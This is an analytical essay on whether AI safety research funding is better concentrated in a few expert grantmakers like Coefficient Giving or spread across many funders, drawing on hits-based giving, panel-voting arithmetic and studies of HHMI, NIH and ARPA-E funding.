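# The Case for Concentrated Expert Grantmaking in a Young Research Field

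## What is concentrated expert grantmaking?

In concentrated expert grantmaking, one or a few funders supply most of a research field's money, and a small staff of specialists decides how to spend it. The alternative is fragmented funding, where many donors, foundations and review panels each choose for themselves. AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is the clearest current case of concentration because one organization, Coefficient Giving, supplied well over half of the field's philanthropic money through 2024. Many people in and around the leading AI companies also think the field is short of time. Their AI timelines, or estimates of how long it will take AI systems to transform the world or match people at most work, are a matter of years.

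### What a grantmaker does

A grantmaker finds, investigates and recommends grants, usually with someone else's money. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes the job in detail, drawing on interviews with grantmakers. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and once employed the guide's author, who discloses both facts. These ties are a reason to be cautious about the guide's enthusiasm for the profession, but less so about its description of the daily work.

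Much of that work comes before anyone applies. Grantmakers go to conferences, read new research to find people with promising ideas, and write requests for proposals, which are public notices of what a funder would like to pay for. One request can bring in 500 project proposals. Responsive grantmaking means choosing among the proposals applicants send in, while active grantmaking means deciding what work the field lacks and then recruiting people to do it.

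Next, the grantmaker investigates whether the project would matter if it went well, and whether these particular people could make it go well. Applicants have an incentive to overstate their record, so a careful grantmaker also talks to their former colleagues and to neutral experts. In some areas of philanthropy, grantmakers rely heavily on rough calculations of benefit per dollar. AI safety grantmakers rely on them less, 80,000 Hours reports, and mostly combine rules of thumb, intuition, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. The grantmaker then decides whether to fund the whole organization or one project, and may promise more money if the group reaches a milestone. A senior colleague or the donor usually has to approve the grant. Afterwards, the grantmaker stays in touch with the group, sometimes once a year and sometimes every two weeks.

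A grantmaker can fund a project it should have rejected (a false positive) or reject one it should have funded (a false negative). Many funders in this field practice hits-based giving, which means accepting that most grants will fail because a few large successes can make up for the rest. A failed grant therefore doesn't prove a false positive, since the bet may have been sensible when the grantmaker made it. This makes the method hard to audit from outside. Funders tend to defend it with successes they pick themselves. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives an impressive example, a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project at Stanford that became MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and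 security.

### A field without agreed standards

In a preparadigmatic field, researchers do not yet agree on the central problems, methods or standards of success. The idea goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that rival schools compete until one prevails, and that researchers in a mature science work within a shared framework, or paradigm.

AI safety fitted this description well in its early years. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), two institutes did almost all of the work in 2014, on a combined $1.75 million. The Future of Humanity Institute studied broad strategic questions about humanity's future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which accounted for roughly half of the field's effort, followed a technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. By 2016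 more than 50 organizations had AI safety programs and several rival agendas had appeared, though the 2014 technical agenda was still the largest coherent research project. The post recommended training leaders for the other agendas, for the sake of diversity.

It is less clear whether the label "preparadigmatic" still fits. Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that a lack of useful research paradigms was no longer the main bottleneck in technical AI safety, and that money and talent were now scarcer. In the same letter, it acknowledged having no single theory of how to make AI go well. These statements are compatible, because a field can have several workable methods without agreement on which of them bear on the problem that matters. On that reading, AI safety has only partly left its preparadigmatic stage.

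A young field has few shared standards for judging research, so neither a review panel nor a grantmaker can rely on them. A grantmaker has to use personal judgment to a degree that would look odd in, say, malaria prevention. This could be a reason to want very good judges or to want many of them.

### What fragmented funding looks like

Small donors are the simplest alternative to concentrated expert grantmaking. Giving What We Can, whose more than 8,000 members pledge at least a tenth of their lifetime income to charity, contributes perhaps $1 million a year to AI safety, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Another alternative is a set of foundations of similar size, each with its own staff and its own view of the problem. A third is peer review, in which a government agency asks researchers to score proposals. The US National Science Foundation set aside $20 million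 for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024. A fourth is open competition. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced about $7 million in awards to 37 research teams around the world.

These funding sources are less varied than they look, because some programs run by different people drew partly on the same money. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, put $5 million into the National Science Foundation's program and shared the cost of the Future of Life Institute's awards with Elon Musk. It also supplied about 40% of the 2022 income of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals.

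### Money, decisions and outlook

"Concentration" can mean that few people own the money, that few people decide who gets it, or that the people deciding think alike. A field can be concentrated in one of these senses and dispersed in another.

Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers a round in which twelve evaluators, called recommenders, advised him. Six sat in a Main Track, three in a Freedom Track and three in a Fairness Track. The S-process combines their views. Each recommender gives a curve for each applicant, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. Tallinn gives a curve of the same form for each recommender, showing how much he values deferring to them. An algorithm combines the curves with his budget, and he can adjust the result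 before it becomes final.

The tracks backed very different groups. The Freedom Track recommended $1,002,000 for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, a research organization, while the Main Track recommended $12,000. For Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, the Main Track recommended $1,245,000 and the Freedom Track $26,000. A track may have recommended little for a group it thought well of, since another dollar does less for a group that someone else has already funded. Even so, a single panel with the whole budget would probably have produced a different list. Tallinn kept a good deal of control through the weights he set and his final adjustments, but he did not pick the projects one by one. Regranting spreads decisions out further. A donor gives several individuals a budget each, to grant on their own judgment.

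In the opposite case, many owners rely on one adviser. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had brought together twelve philanthropic partners who committed over $125 million to a pooled fund against lead poisoning, a cause outside AI safety. One of the donors had settled on lead independently and suggested the fund, but one organization's research now largely guides where all twelve partners' money goes. Donors can also follow an adviser more loosely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the same recommenders' stated values would have supported with another $5 million or $15 million, and any other donor can use the list. Lightcone Commons, a newer platform, lets funders keep control of their own money while they defer to shared evaluators and split the cost of grants.

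Similarity of outlook is the hardest of these to observe. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors and discloses that interest, argues for more big funders in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). He concedes that new foundations might add little diversity of thought if they all hire from the same small circle, though he believes plenty of able people work outside it. If the staff of ten foundations trained in the same programs and read the same forum, those foundations may hold fewer than ten distinct views. Separate donors can also resemble each other financially. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the wealth of both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the donor behind most of Coefficient's giving, depends heavily on how well the AI industry does.

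### The main funders

Coefficient began as a joint project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017 under the name Open Philanthropy. It took its present name on November 18, 2025. That year it directed over $1 billion across all its causes, including a little over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

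| Funder | What it does | Giving to AI safety in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Investigates and makes grants in about a dozen causes, with its own staff | Over $400 million |
| Good Ventures | Supplies most of Coefficient's money | Within Coefficient's figure |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises major donors and runs some funds of its own | Over $60 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn | About $35 million, all causes |
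| Macroscopic Ventures | Funds work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | About $30 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps | About $10 million, from its average yearly fundraising |
| Manifund | Runs a public platform where regrantors and donors fund projects | About $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects | About $3 million, a rough estimate |

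These figures are approximate and overlap a little because some funders give through others. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, AI accounts for about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total. Coefficient accounts for nearly three quarters of the combined total. It also has more staff. By mid-2026 it had about 70 people working on AI safety and Longview had 13, while Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund each had about one.

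Funding for AI safety has grown steeply. An 80,000 Hours guide compares donations of around $9 million in 2017 with the more than $400 million that Coefficient alone gave in 2025, a figure Coefficient shared privately with the guide's author. The 2017 figure is uncertain. It appears to come from the AI Impacts post, which forecast total spending of $10.5 million for that year, called the forecast a "very loose guess", and included the safety teams of companies such as Google DeepMind. Because the comparison is between a whole field's expected spending and one funder's grants, a like-for-like count would, if anything, show more growth. Much of the rise is recent. Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety research went from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

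### The argument in five premises

The case for concentration rests on these claims:

1. Judgment: experienced grantmakers who know the field pick better projects than scattered donors or panels do, and such people are scarce.
2. Project creation: a young field lacks many of the organizations it needs, and a large funder with a view of the whole can find founders and help them start.
3. Speed: a few funders with big budgets and trusted staff can commit money before a founder takes another job or the work comes too late to matter.
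4. Coordination: deciders who share information and a strategy can cover gaps, avoid paying twice for the same work, and see to the division of cognitive labor, the way a research community's people are spread over rival approaches.
5. Quality control: when any one of several funders can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful projects get money too often. This is the unilateralist's curse, and fewer funders means fewer chances for it to operate.

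If all five premises hold, a donor with new money does better to give it to an established expert funder than to set up another one. The premises about judgment and project creation are mainly reasons to want experts. They support having *few* funders only if good grantmakers are too rare to staff many organizations, or if the work needs a budget and an overview that small funders lack. The premises about coordination and quality control directly concern the number of independent decision-makers, and someone could accept both while having a low opinion of everyone's expertise.

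Concentrated grantmaking has two main drawbacks. One is that it creates a single point of failure. If the dominant funder loses its money, its reputation or its interest in a subject, its grantees may have no one else to fund them. Lewars proposes a useful test, which is to ask whether any other funder could become a grantee's majority supporter if the present one withdrew. He thinks the answer is no for a large number of Coefficient's grantees.

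The other is correlated errors, mistakes that several decision-makers tend to make together because they share information, training or assumptions. A project that one program officer wrongly rejects may still get money from a funder who thinks differently, but not if every funder has the same blind spot. The error can also spread to people who never apply. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which organizations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. If an organization drops an idea at that stage, no grantmaker sees it, and it won't appear in any record of rejected applications.

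## Do a few expert funders pick better projects?

Supporters of concentration think that good judgment about grants takes a lot of work to acquire, and that a larger budget spreads that work over more dollars. A full-time grantmaker can compare each proposal with hundreds of others. Grantees tell a major funder about problems they would never publish, and the funder sees what became of its earlier grants. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, counts both kinds of knowledge among the organization's main advantages. It has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015. Someone who gives away $5,000 a year has little of this knowledge and couldn't sensibly spend months acquiring it.

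Big successes are rare, so it takes many grants to tell a better grantmaker from a weaker one. Suppose one picks a big success one time in ten and another one time in twenty. After 20 grants each, the better one still has a 12% chance of no successes at all, and the weaker one has a 26% chance of two or more, so a donor could easily back the wrong person. After 200 grants each, the expected counts are 20 and 10, and a mix-up is very unlikely. A large funder can therefore learn whom to trust much sooner than a small one, provided it can recognize a success. A malaria charity can check whether infections fell, but nobody can directly observe whether a policy paper made an AI catastrophe less likely. Experience in AI policy may therefore teach a grantmaker less than the number of grants would suggest.

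### Hits-based giving

The best-known defense of giving experts wide discretion is Holden Karnofsky's *Hits-based giving* (2016), written when he led Open Philanthropy. The essay compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Each prevents 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares only about the average should be indifferent between them, and should choose the gamble if its payoff is any larger.

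Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy resembles the gamble. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky admitted that such a list may suffer from survivorship bias, since people forget the failures, but replied that the pool was small because each of these donors would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists in their area. The reply is only partly convincing, because even a few donors can have made many failed grants that people have forgotten.

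If an idea already appeals to most informed people, someone has probably funded it. Neglected ideas, including some excellent ones, will therefore tend to look weak or strange to most experts. For this reason, Karnofsky advised funders to "minimize the number of people setting strategy and making decisions." He argued that a compromise among many people is usually defensible but rarely extraordinary. He also did not require strong evidence, defer to expert consensus, or expect that staff could fully justify every grant in writing.

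Karnofsky acknowledged the drawback that program officers are often friends with the people they fund, and he himself shared a house with people who had similar interests in philanthropy. He proposed safeguards, such as disclosing these ties to decision-makers and seeking out the best counterarguments, but he thought that avoiding such grants altogether would mean giving up too much.

Karnofsky argues for having few people make each decision, which is different from having few funders. He wrote that he would be more hopeful about a world where individuals pursue ideas that excite them than one where they first agree on which ideas to pursue. A hundred donors acting independently would fit that description fairly well.

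### Four votes out of five

Suppose 40% of qualified experts would back a project. A panel of five, drawn at random from all qualified experts and voting independently, funds it only if at least four vote yes. The chance of exactly four yes votes is 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6, or 7.7%, and the chance of five is 0.4⁵, or 1.0%. So the panel funds the project about 8.7% of the time, while one grantmaker drawn at random from the same pool and deciding alone funds it 40% of the time.

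The table shows the same calculation for projects with more and less support. It also includes a case in which a grantmaker's superior judges each grant from scratch and can veto it.

| Experts who would back the project | One grantmaker acting alone | Grantmaker and superior must both agree | Panel needing four votes out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 8.7% |
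| 80% | 80% | 64% | 74% |

The choice between a lone grantmaker and a panel matters a great deal for contested projects but makes little difference to popular ones. It also affects bad projects, since a lone grantmaker funds one in ten of the projects that nine in ten experts would refuse, while a panel funds almost none of them. Sole authority is better only if contested projects contain enough hits to outweigh these extra false positives.

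None of this depends on the funder's size. A one-person foundation funds the contested project 40% of the time, and a billion-dollar funder with a five-person committee funds it 8.7% of the time. Several small funders acting separately would back it more often than either, since any one of them could say yes. Large organizations also tend to add approvals. At Open Philanthropy in 2016, both Karnofsky and Cari Tuna had to agree to every grant. If a program officer and those two had each judged the project independently, it would have passed only 6.4% of the time, less often than with the panel. Karnofsky's remedy was for him and Tuna to trust program officers. They would question an officer's reasoning without demanding to be convinced of all of it, and would question it less as the officer built up a record.

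The calculation may also make the panel look worse than it is, because it assumes the experts vote independently, and real experts don't. If all five trained together and always agree, the panel funds the project 40% of the time, just as one expert would.

### Evidence from science funding

Two American funders of medical research make a useful comparison because they support the same kind of science in very different ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, chooses researchers and lets them change direction. It usually appoints them for five years, is lenient at the first review, and renews most of them at least once. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, mostly funds specified projects for three to five years and is less forgiving of failure at renewal.

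In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists who joined the Howard Hughes program between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed NIH grants to run their labs. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's output changed. By their preferred estimate, joining the program raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that ranked below their own least-cited earlier work in citations. Increases in both highly cited and poorly cited papers are what one would expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks.

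There are other possible explanations for the Howard Hughes results. The institute may have spotted scientists who were about to do their best work, although that fits less well with the extra flops. Its scientists also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than those on NIH grants. Money alone probably doesn't account for the jump in top papers, because *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022) found that better-funded labs publish more, but with little difference in average quality. No one seems to have replicated the Howard Hughes comparison. Later critiques of peer review, such as *'Science by consensus' impedes scientific creativity and progress* (2024), cite it without testing it again.

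Even at face value, the result gives little support to concentration. A jury of senior scientists chose the Howard Hughes investigators, so the result can't be credited to a lone grantmaker. Scientists also benefited because the institute gave them an alternative to a much larger funder, the NIH. The institute committed almost $700 million a year when the NIH budget was $28.4 billion.

Azoulay and colleagues open with the story of Mario Capecchi, which supports the same conclusion. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and unanimously disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put most of his effort into the third anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it. Since the reviewers agreed, putting any one of them in charge would have changed nothing. Capecchi succeeded because he could redirect the money once he had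 it.

A more direct test of expert discretion comes from ARPA-E, a US agency that funds new energy technology. Outside experts score each proposal, but a program director, hired for a three-year term, recommends which to fund, and the agency nearly always follows the recommendation. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and followed 165 completed projects. About half of those projects would not have been funded if the agency had chosen by score alone. Directors favored proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even when another reviewer gave a low score.

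The low-ranked projects did about as well as the others in producing papers, patent applications and commercial activity. The clearest exception was projects that would have lost out if proposals had been ranked by their *lowest* score. These were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. These findings are encouraging for the directors, but Goldstein and Kearney had no results for the proposals that the directors rejected, some of which might have done better still. The follow-up was also too short to catch the rare, large successes that would justify taking risks.

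Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, followed both the winners and the losers among 14,276 applicants for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008. Agency staff often skipped applicants with good review scores to fund others with worse ones. The applicants whom staff favored were about 5 percentage points less likely to win an independent NIH research grant later than those who were skipped, even though the skipped applicants did not get the fellowship.

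That result is serious evidence against discretion, with two qualifications. Later NIH grants also depend on review panels, so the measure favors scientists whom panels like. The staff also decided jointly and considered their institutes' priorities, which is very different from one expert championing an unpopular idea.

Clancy's *What does peer review know?* cites several studies in which review scores predict later impact, though far from precisely. Goldstein and Kearney describe two analyses of the same NIH data, one of which found that better-scored grants yielded more papers and citations, while the other found that scores revealed little about most grants. ARPA-E's directors took reviewers' scores into account, and an extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points. Taken together, the studies support giving the decision to an expert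 who listens to reviewers and may overrule them. They don't show whether a field needs one such expert or many, and they come from sciences with more settled standards than AI safety has.

### The record in AI safety

Coefficient's early grant to MATS, made when the program had no permanent full-time staff, looks like good judgment, but a funder that made hundreds of small grants with no skill would probably also have a few successes. Judging Coefficient's skill would require the full list of comparable grants, the outcome of each, and some idea of how the projects it rejected fared.

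Nobody has published such a list. Funders rarely publicize failures, and doing so would embarrass the grantees too. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of Open Philanthropy's grants to fill this gap and offered $1,500 for carrying it out. The public record may also leave out some good grants. A former member of Coefficient's AI governance team has said that many of the most impressive successes he knows about are too sensitive to describe. That may well be true, but outsiders can't give much weight to successes they can't examine.

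### How much does full-time expertise add?

Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders are temporary. They spend a month or two looking at applicants and then direct millions of dollars. In 2026, Coefficient was advertising for more grantmakers and warning that money would otherwise sit unspent for a year. This puzzled one of the fund's occasional recommenders, who reasoned that if the temporary recommenders choose well, Coefficient should be able to do the same quickly, and if the work is too hard for them, the fund should stop. He named five organizations, including MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well.

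Muehlhauser replied that a good organization can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient, so as not to depend on a single source. It may have useful ways to spend more that still fall short of Coefficient's standard. Its needs may have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue. He also knew specific things that made him doubt some of the groups the part-timers had backed, and he wondered whether the part-timers would have chosen differently with more time. He expected his new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and on active grantmaking, which takes far more work per dollar than judging applications.

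This is a reasonable defense of full-time staff, but it supports only part of the judgment premise. Two of the four reasons are about Coefficient's shortage of time, which a second competent funder would relieve. The private information is an advantage, though Coefficient could share some of it, as another participant in the discussion suggested. Muehlhauser also said several of his generalist grantmakers had come straight from university and had directed large sums within 18 months. If newcomers can do that, either the judgment takes less time to build than the premise assumes, or it comes mainly from the organization's records and senior staff. The second possibility better supports concentration, because a new foundation could hire bright graduates but would not have the records.

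Manifund, the regranting platform, makes a bolder claim for part-timers in its appeal for 2026, arguing that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This can be true even if the professional is the better judge. Most people who know a field have come across one or two excellent opportunities through friends or colleagues, and they fund those first. By the last $100,000, a professional who must place tens of millions of dollars has already funded the best opportunities they know of and moved on to weaker ones.

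Manifund gives the example of Joel Becker, one of its regrantors, who learned that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask for the modest support his research needed. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

Manifund's main example is Timaeus, a research group that received its initial funding of $143,000 from four regrantors in August 2023. Timaeus grew and merged with another group, Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has ever made. Manifund estimates that if the early grants had bought shares, the stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its whole regranting program had cost.

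The calculation has the same weakness as the MATS story, since Manifund picked its best case while raising money. It also measures a grant's success by what a larger funder later paid, so if Coefficient was wrong about the merged group, the 53-fold gain is wrong too. Timaeus does show that people outside the main funder can find a promising group before the main funder makes it a priority. The four who did so were hardly amateurs. One was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI labs. The example therefore supports spreading money among experts much more strongly than spreading it among the general public.

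### Informal judgment and written criteria

The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied the US Congress on AI safety, shut down in 2025 after Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several other funders turned it down. Its head had earlier spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges used a written scoring rubric. A housing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, and all applicants could see the final scores. He complained that the major AI safety funders had nothing comparable. His rejection letters contained no scores or benchmarks. The Long-Term Future Fund did rate applications from −5 to +5, but it had no fixed list of factors for deciding the rating.

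He also thought informal judgment had tilted the field toward research. By his count, AI governance in the United States had about three researchers for every advocate, and the grantmaking teams had an even stronger research background. People who have written papers may find papers easier to appreciate, in which case a bigger team with the same background would have the same preference.

He had an obvious stake, and a ratio of three to one doesn't show what the right ratio would be. Open Philanthropy gave other reasons in its letter. It doubted the group's political skill and noted that lobbying organizations are politically sensitive and get less favorable tax treatment, which makes donations to them scarce.

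Funders in this field also have good reasons to be wary of rubrics. If a funder gives points for meetings with congressional staff, advocates will hold more meetings, whether or not they are useful. The value of a new research agenda can't be counted as easily as apartments can. Karnofsky objected more generally that a rule is a poor fit for hits-based giving if it would have screened out the greatest past successes, and a demand for measurable results might well have done so. In response, the complainant proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well as their number, and letting grantmakers override the total if they write down why.

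The evidence on judgment gives him some support. Ginther and Heggeness cite older research in which fixed formulas outperformed experts who judged case by case, and a more recent study in which managers' discretion led to worse hiring. ARPA-E combines scores with discretion. Reviewers rate every proposal, the director can depart from their ratings, and the agency records both the ratings and the director's decisions. An AI safety funder could copy this at modest cost. If it also tracked the applicants it rejected, it could learn after a few years whether its experts had chosen better than the scores would have.

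## Should funders create projects or wait for applications?

Better scoring helps a funder choose among the proposals it receives, but it can't help with projects that nobody proposes. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Muehlhauser wrote that most activities that would make advanced AI go better had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications. His remedy is active grantmaking. His examples of the missing work include policy work in neglected countries, a sturdier system for reporting AI incidents, and technology for verifying international AI treaties.

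### From a gap to an organization

In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) divides the work of starting a project into three parts: working out what the field needs, designing a project that meets the need, and running it. In responsive grantmaking, the applicant does all three, and the grantmaker judges the problem, the plan and the person together. Kim objects that few people are good at every part. Those who best understand what the field lacks often have senior jobs they won't leave, and a good strategist may be a poor manager.

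In active grantmaking, the funder takes over much of the work. Suppose a grantmaker worries that someone will steal an AI system's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the system. The grantmaker would start by asking security experts how a theft might happen and who is already trying to prevent it. If nobody was working on an important defense, the grantmaker would outline an organization to build it. Muehlhauser's list includes one such defense, router software that would help companies detect and block attempts to copy weights out of their networks. The outline might cover who would use the software, what a first version would cost and how the project could fail.

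Next, the grantmaker looks for a founder, which can mean persuading a security engineer to leave a well-paid job. Muehlhauser's team reshapes each outlined project around its founder's strengths and views. A first grant pays for a trial period in which the founder tests the plan and hires a few people. The grantmaker then decides whether to expand the organization, ask for a different plan or stop funding.

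A request for proposals falls between the two methods, since the funder chooses the problems and applicants supply the plans and the people. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research listed 21 areas. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million over five months, mostly in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. It marked its favorite topics, as well as three topics that would face a high bar, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. It would consider ideas outside the list but gave priority to those on it, and it admitted that the list was biased toward areas its evaluators knew.

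| Step | Responsive grantmaking | Request for proposals | Active grantmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Applicant | Funder | Funder |
| Designing the project | Applicant | Applicant | Funder, then founder |
| Finding someone to run it | Applicant volunteers | Applicant volunteers after seeing the call | Funder recruits |
| Deciding whether to expand or stop | Funder, as an outside judge | Funder, having chosen the problem | Funder, having helped design the project |

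In practice, these methods overlap, and it can be hard to say whether the funder or the grantee created a project. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. According to 80,000 Hours, the institute had already considered the idea, and Hazell's advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

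### Coefficient's change of method

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance invited ideas from individuals and organizations anywhere in the world, with a deadline of January 25, 2026. That spring, Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient had closed the request so that staff could spend more time creating new grantees, though he would have preferred to have enough staff to do both. He said his team hadn't received good applications to fill some critical gaps, and shorter AI timelines made it less willing to wait for them. He estimated that the field needed dozens of new projects, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialized outside auditors.

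In September, Coefficient Giving went further with *Project Tailwind* (2026), a public call for people to found AI safety organizations. It said in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. It plans to find these people through talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, direct approaches, and pitch days run with other organizations (*About Project Tailwind*).

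Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three levels of funding. A founder can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organization and expand it over 18 to 36 months. Grants for further growth can exceed $200 million. Founders may propose their own ideas, so Tailwind is partly an open call. But it is for people ready to start an organization or a new team within one, while the governance request also covered research and training programs. Coefficient also warns it may not answer every submission.

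Coefficient does not appear to have announced any Tailwind grants as of early December 2026. When it launched the project, it also reported granting $160 million to Resolution and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, but it did not present either as a Tailwind grant. Muehlhauser considers his team's earlier active grants a great success, but he named none of them when making that claim, so outsiders have little evidence for judging it.

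### Does creating projects require a large funder?

One argument for large funders is that they can see more of the field. Alex Lawsen, a senior program officer at Coefficient, says the job gives him an inside view of about ten organizations at once. A grantmaker in that position can compare several proposals aimed at similar problems and notice what all of them leave out, which is something a donor who hears from two groups a year can't do.

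Even so, a large funder doesn't see the whole field. Hazell has said that after a decade of grantmaking, Coefficient still had a surprising number of important areas that few people had examined closely, and that a week of shallow research could turn up exciting opportunities. Kim reports, from conversations with grantmakers, that the major funders seem to have no explicit written strategy to judge proposals against. If so, they are less coherent than the argument assumes.

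People outside the big funders can also look for gaps. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes and $1,000 for each idea, then helps find money and a leader for the project. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ people full-time to identify neglected problems and plan projects around them. These groups could supply project outlines to many funders.

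Creating an organization also takes a lot of staff time. Suppose each attempt takes one grantmaker ten weeks and has a one in four chance of producing an organization that lasts. In a 40-week working year, a funder with one grantmaker can make four attempts, and there is a 32% chance that they all fail. A funder with ten grantmakers can make 40 attempts, which would produce ten lasting organizations on average and almost certainly at least a few. A small funder may therefore find the risk of complete failure hard to accept, but that risk needn't be a problem for the field as a whole. Ten separate funders with one grantmaker each would also produce ten lasting organizations on average, if they were equally skilled and didn't duplicate one another's work.

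A large funder has an advantage if it can hire specialists. Coefficient has advertised for recruiters whose whole job would be to find founders. Hiring one makes little sense for a foundation that tries to start four projects a year, but small funders could share a recruiter, much as they could share the Institute for Progress's project plans.

Follow-on money is a stronger argument for having a large funder. An engineer who gives up a good salary for a new organization will want to know who might fund its third year. Coefficient can point to large grants its staff have recommended, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. By comparison, Longview, the second-largest funder, gave just over $60 million to all AI safety work in 2025.

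Open Philanthropy published a historical case study that shows why a long commitment matters. One philanthropist backed a new think tank, the Center for Global Development, for the long term, and it became influential. Similar institutes without such a backer took on short-term contracts for governments and international agencies, which left them less time for independent work. The center needed one patient donor, but that donor didn't have to dominate the field. Tailwind doesn't guarantee such patience, since founders may apply for more money whenever they are ready but Coefficient doesn't promise to grant it.

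A project can start with one funder and expand with another. Timaeus started with money from four Manifund regrantors, and Coefficient paid for its expansion. This works well when a project can start small and a larger funder is likely to be interested later, but less well when the project needs $20 million at the outset.

A funder doesn't need Coefficient's budget to choose a neglected problem and ask people to work on it. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, for example, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures jointly request work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. They expect to allocate about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Their request sets the topic but is not a search for founders.

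### What ARPA-E can teach

Program directors at ARPA-E, the energy research agency, design programs as well as choosing among proposals. Goldstein and Kearney explain that each new director builds a program around specific technical targets before the agency asks anyone to apply. A 2010 program on electric-car batteries aimed for a cost of $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, when the typical cost was $800 to $1,200. The agency put $35 million into ten teams from companies, universities and national laboratories.

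After that, directors alter a project's milestones, budget and timeline when necessary, according to a 2017 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The U.S. Code makes the head of the agency responsible for ending programs that aren't achieving their goals. In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) list directors' authority to design programs, select projects and manage them as a key element of the model. They think the model suits mission-oriented research on early-stage technologies, which is a fair description of much technical AI safety work.

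Goldstein and Kearney's results are less useful here than on the question of judgment. Their comparison of low-ranked projects with the rest tests whether directors choose sensibly, not whether a program that a director designed achieves more than an open call with the same budget. The agency's directors also mostly set problems for outside teams to solve, which is closer to a request for proposals than to headhunting founders.

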